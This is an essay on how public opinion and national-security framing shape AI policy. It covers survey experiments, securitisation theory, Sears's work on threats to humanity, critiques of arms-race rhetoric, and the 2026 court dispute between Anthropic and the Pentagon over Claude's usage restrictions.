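Polls can't show why people changed their minds. Researchers can learn more by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing the answers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines affect concern about AI in three experiments on 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. Participants answered the questionnaire within minutes of reading, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. They also measured concern only when people were asked about AI, not whether anyone would later rank it above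 the cost of living.

Research on climate change suggests that warnings affect people's beliefs more than their support for action. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming greatly improved their estimates of that agreement. It only slightly increased their own belief in climate change and their worry about it, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that most scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. AI specialists disagree too much to offer the public even this kind of consensus message.

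Security framing has weaker and less predictable effects. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and gave some of them short texts about AI and China. One stressed keeping America's lead, another the danger of an arms race, and a third the common interests of humanity. The texts changed little, and the clearest effect was that the arms-race warning lowered support for spending more on military AI. In a 2012 study by Teresa Myers and colleagues, an article presenting climate change as a national-security threat tended to anger people who already doubted climate change, the readers one might have expected it to win over.

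The largest shift came in the 2025 Gallup survey, from a question about foreign rivals. When asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, 39 percent of Americans supported it and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 percent were in support and 32 percent opposed. This was not a randomised experiment, and the two questions differed in the situation they described as well as in their wording. But the result suggests that mentioning a foreign rival increases public support for building AI weapons, while warnings about AI itself make people favour more caution.

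General arguments seem to have little effect once people have a view. After the voters in Echelon's survey read six arguments for data centres, support for an AI data centre rose from 27 to 31 percent. They had first considered six claims against data centres, so this was a fairly hard test.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent in both the United States and Italy and 16 percent in South Korea. South Korea has a hostile neighbour with skilled hackers, so exposure to foreign attack does not explain which countries worry most.

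In Britain, worry about AI also grew around the time of the September warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A rise in two countries in the same month suggests that people were responding to the same international news and not only to their own politicians. For this short episode, the shared timing favours agenda-setting over Zaller's account.

AI was no more of a priority in other countries than in America. In Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), people in 107 countries mostly named the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The interviews came before the events of 2026, so they can't show whether any country has since reacted more strongly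 than the United States.

### Whether the public followed or led

American concern about AI rose in 2023, which does not fit the scaling argument's placement of the public last in the order of recognition. Pew found that 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure was 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed within about two points of that since.

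The public was uneasy about AI before most large American companies listed it as a risk in their annual reports, and Americans widely expected foreign AI attacks a year before the Treasury called in the bank chiefs. Specialists had worried even longer. Their best-known public warnings appeared in the spring of 2023, when millions of people were first trying chatbots, so timing alone cannot separate the two influences on public opinion. Chatbots probably reached more people than open letters did, and scaling curves reached very few.

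The public's early concern was broad and vague, and it has not grown into the recognition that specialists wanted. Most voters want new AI regulations and think Trump's administration and Congress take the risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent preferred keeping safety rules to developing AI as fast as possible, while 79 percent also thought it important for America to stay ahead of other countries, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

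Voters have not yet had to face the drawbacks of those rules. Downs would expect support to fall if slower development led to lower share prices, a lost contract at a local employer or a Chinese model at the top of the rankings. Support for action on climate change was also broad in 1988, and the Senate's unanimous vote came nine years later, when diplomats were about to agree on binding emissions limits.

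## How a security framing changes the original warning

People who agree that AI is a security matter can still want opposite things. A senator who wants to beat China to superintelligence and a campaigner who wants nobody to build it can both call their aim national security. A government's response to a warning depends on what it thinks is threatened and by whom.

### Securitisation theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They wanted to explain how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security, whether or not the danger is real. In their account:

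1. Someone with authority, such as a president or a general, says that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state.
2. An audience whose consent matters, such as a legislature or the voters, accepts the claim.
3. The government can then take exceptional measures that the audience would normally reject, such as detention without trial.

Many attempts to frame an issue as a security matter stop at the first step. *Emergency measures* compares terrorism with climate change and describes governments' different treatment of the two as puzzling, since Islamist terrorism has killed comparatively few people and the harms from climate change keep growing.

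The third step is stricter than the "action" grade of recognition, which a government can reach by passing an ordinary law. The EU's AI Act is a poor example of securitisation because it went through years of normal legislative bargaining. A much better example is the American directive of June 2026 that shut down two of Anthropic's models overnight.

The theory also explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains what governments then do about it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the EU and China describe the threat in similar terms but have built very different systems in response. Chinese officials, for example, treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, which leads to broad, state-centred regulation.

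### Three messages about AI and security

At least three different claims count as recognising AI as a security matter.

| Message | What is at risk | Where the threat comes from | Usual remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an asset to win | National power | A rival that gets ahead | Build faster and remove obstacles | Trump's Genesis Mission |
| AI is a weapon in others' hands | The country and its people | Hostile states, criminals, terrorists | Guard the models and deny access | Chip export controls |
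| AI is a danger to everyone | Humanity | The technology, or the race to build it | Slow down and agree on shared limits | The warning in *Qiushi* |

One person can believe all three. Hendrycks and colleagues divide their case in much the same way, into strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control. But the remedies conflict. Building faster may help a country win, but it leaves less time to test whether a model is safe. Guarding model weights helps prevent theft but does almost nothing about a model its own developer can't control.

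Specialists who warn governments about the third danger therefore take a risk, because officials may accept that AI is extremely powerful and conclude that they need to get it first.

### Sears on threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this problem until his death in 2023. His dissertation asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humankind. He called this "macrosecuritization failure", according to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page. Macrosecuritisation is securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, in this case humanity.

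Sears looked at ten attempts to rally states against such a threat:

- on nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, non-proliferation, nuclear winter and the campaign for a complete ban;
- on the environment: the ozone hole, global warming, the later "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity;
- biological weapons and AI.

He examined three of them in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. In each he traced a contest between two accounts of the danger, one about the survival of humanity and the other about the survival of the nation. He explained which account prevailed among the great powers by how stable the balance of power was, how much influence interested groups had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat. Attempts failed when leaders feared the rival power more than the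 shared danger.

Atomic energy is an example of this pattern. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government would accept being vulnerable in the meantime, and the plan failed at the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

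Sears's record includes failures, but the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons were at least partial successes. Three of those four involved the superpowers' own arsenals during the Cold War, so rivalry makes agreement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Ten cases are too few to separate rivalry from other causes, and cost is an obvious alternative explanation. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. No government has an equally easy substitute for its nuclear weapons or its coal. The reasoning may also be circular. If a government's refusal to cooperate counts both as the failure and as evidence that national thinking prevailed, almost no case could count against the explanation.

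### The critique of "Situational Awareness"

One critic has applied Sears's distinction to *Situational Awareness*. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before progress explodes. The critic concludes that persuading officials to see AI as a contest for national survival, as the essay tries to do, makes such a contest more likely.

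Word counts are crude evidence about an essay written to persuade American officials. Aschenbrenner also devotes a chapter to the problem of controlling systems smarter than people. He argues that winning is partly a means to safety, because a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment.

The main question is whether a government that believes its survival depends on being first would later choose to pause. The critic doubts it. The missile gap partly supports this doubt, since American spending continued after satellites had shown that the gap did not exist. But nobody can test the doubt on AI until a country has a large lead and a reason to give up part of it.

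Research on races gives a further reason for caution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a mathematical model in which a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. In that model, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. American and Chinese companies are closely matched, judging by the models they sell to the public.

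### How security language can weaken safety rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the ban was needed to beat China, but it did not become law.

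Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real national-security problems, but he argues that deregulation delivers none of its three promised benefits.

The first is a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. This is his best point, and the short lag of open-weight models since then supports it. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly would answer that even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

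The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research he relies on concerns pollution. A carmaker that has to meet an emissions standard develops a cleaner engine it can sell, but it is much less clear that an AI company required to test its models for bioweapons skills gets anything comparable.

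The third promise is greater security. Abiri expects deregulation to make machine-scale disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to encourage companies to deploy systems they cannot control. This is all plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his first point. If abilities spread between countries within months, American rules can delay a dangerous ability only until someone abroad publishes a model that has it. The delay may still be worthwhile, because defenders can use it to repair software. But the argument supports international rules much more strongly than national ones.

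Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, make a different argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later founded modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose the public to more risk than people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it the public would bear.

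According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and AI safety organisations now invoke a race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify putting AI quickly into military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these systems would fail the tests that engineers apply to aircraft or reactors, and that the same groups use safety engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in much looser senses. As a result, they warn, armed forces could end up relying on software their enemies can exploit.

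The worry about unreliable military software is reasonable, and military officials can share it without believing in superintelligence. But the history in the article weakens its claim about arms races. Starr developed his strict methods in the middle of a nuclear arms race, so a sense of national danger does not by itself lower safety standards. It seems to matter more whether officials see an accident as part of the danger. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat companies and safety advocates as though they wanted the same thing, although many advocates want slower deployment.

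### Restraint in the national interest

The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test of whether national interest can support restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of America's stocks, mostly out of national self-interest. The weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear missiles, and poorer countries could learn from an American programme how to kill cheaply on a huge scale. The convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

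The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed more than 60 people. Even so, Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons held up reasonably well, because its main benefits to the United States did not depend on Soviet honesty. Security reasoning led to restraint once officials considered how a world full of these weapons would affect their own country.

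A smaller example from AI policy is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country is safer if a software error can't launch the other's missiles. Neither government had to give up anything it was known to want, and the agreement had no means of verification. It shows that rivals can agree on a specific use of AI, which is much easier than agreeing to limit how capable the models become.

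*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) extends the national-interest argument to superintelligence itself. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, it argues that a government falling behind has reason to attack. This argument again assumes governments will believe superintelligence is close. It adds that spies might steal the leader's model and erase the lead.

*When Is Securitization Morally Required* holds that a security framing is permissible when it has a reasonable chance of being the best way to deal with the threat, and obligatory only after plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed. By that standard, nobody could yet claim an obligation to treat AI as an emergency in the United States, because Congress has not tried ordinary legislation on testing frontier models.

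### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government applied the language of national security to one of its own AI suppliers. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models for some time and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

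Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want any supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations, and in January he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts.

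On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Several agencies cut off access that day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March, and the company sued on 9 March.

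The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, and no retaliation |

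In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Washington ruling still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,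 2026).

The judges disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model the Pentagon has already installed. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under the broader law, the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

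The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, because a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. Officials said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a mission-critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses.

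That concern justifies buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that. It does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Officials also did not act as though they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. The day after it, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April.

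The Pentagon relied mainly on the first message. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and demanded unrestricted access to them. He then applied the second message to Anthropic, using laws Congress had written largely to stop foreign saboteurs. Anthropic also relied on the first message when it sold Claude to intelligence agencies. Its objection to autonomous weapons was closest to the third, since a model that makes mistakes with lethal force endangers everyone near it. Its objection to surveillance was an unusual version of the second, in which the dangerous user is the company's own government.

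The case fits the theory of securitisation well, including the uncertain second step. Hegseth named a threat and immediately took exceptional measures, without first giving Anthropic a hearing. Federal agencies went along, one court accepted the claim and another rejected it. The case also supports Abiri's fear that officials will use national security to remove limits on AI. But in June the same administration used national security to impose much tighter limits on the same company's models. An official's willingness to call AI a security matter is therefore a poor guide to whether the official wants more safety rules or fewer.

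### Who gains from the framing

Nearly everyone who calls AI a security matter has something to gain. AI companies can win defence contracts and ask for electricity, lighter regulation and curbs on Chinese competitors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Defence contractors sell the systems that the military puts AI models into. Agencies can ask for larger budgets and wider powers.

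Safety advocates gain attention, donations and access to officials. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and accuse them of taking decisions about acceptable risk away from the public. Speaking for all of humanity can also be a way to claim authority over it. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

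People who deny the danger have interests too. A company that sells AI models profits if officials believe the risks are exaggerated, and a politician who promises growth would rather not hear about them.

A person's stake in a claim is a good reason to give their word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. People who stood to gain warned of both the missile gap and Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and only independent measurements showed that the gap was imaginary and the model's skills were real.

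Acting against one's own interest is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which it could have avoided by signing the clause. But it may also have gained customers and recruits who admired its refusal. Either way, whether Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons has to be settled by testing, not by Anthropic's sincerity.

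Officials can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network, so warnings about AI hacking are fairly easy to check. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a future system would escape human control everywhere, and people who cannot check that warning tend to judge it by the motives of whoever delivers it.
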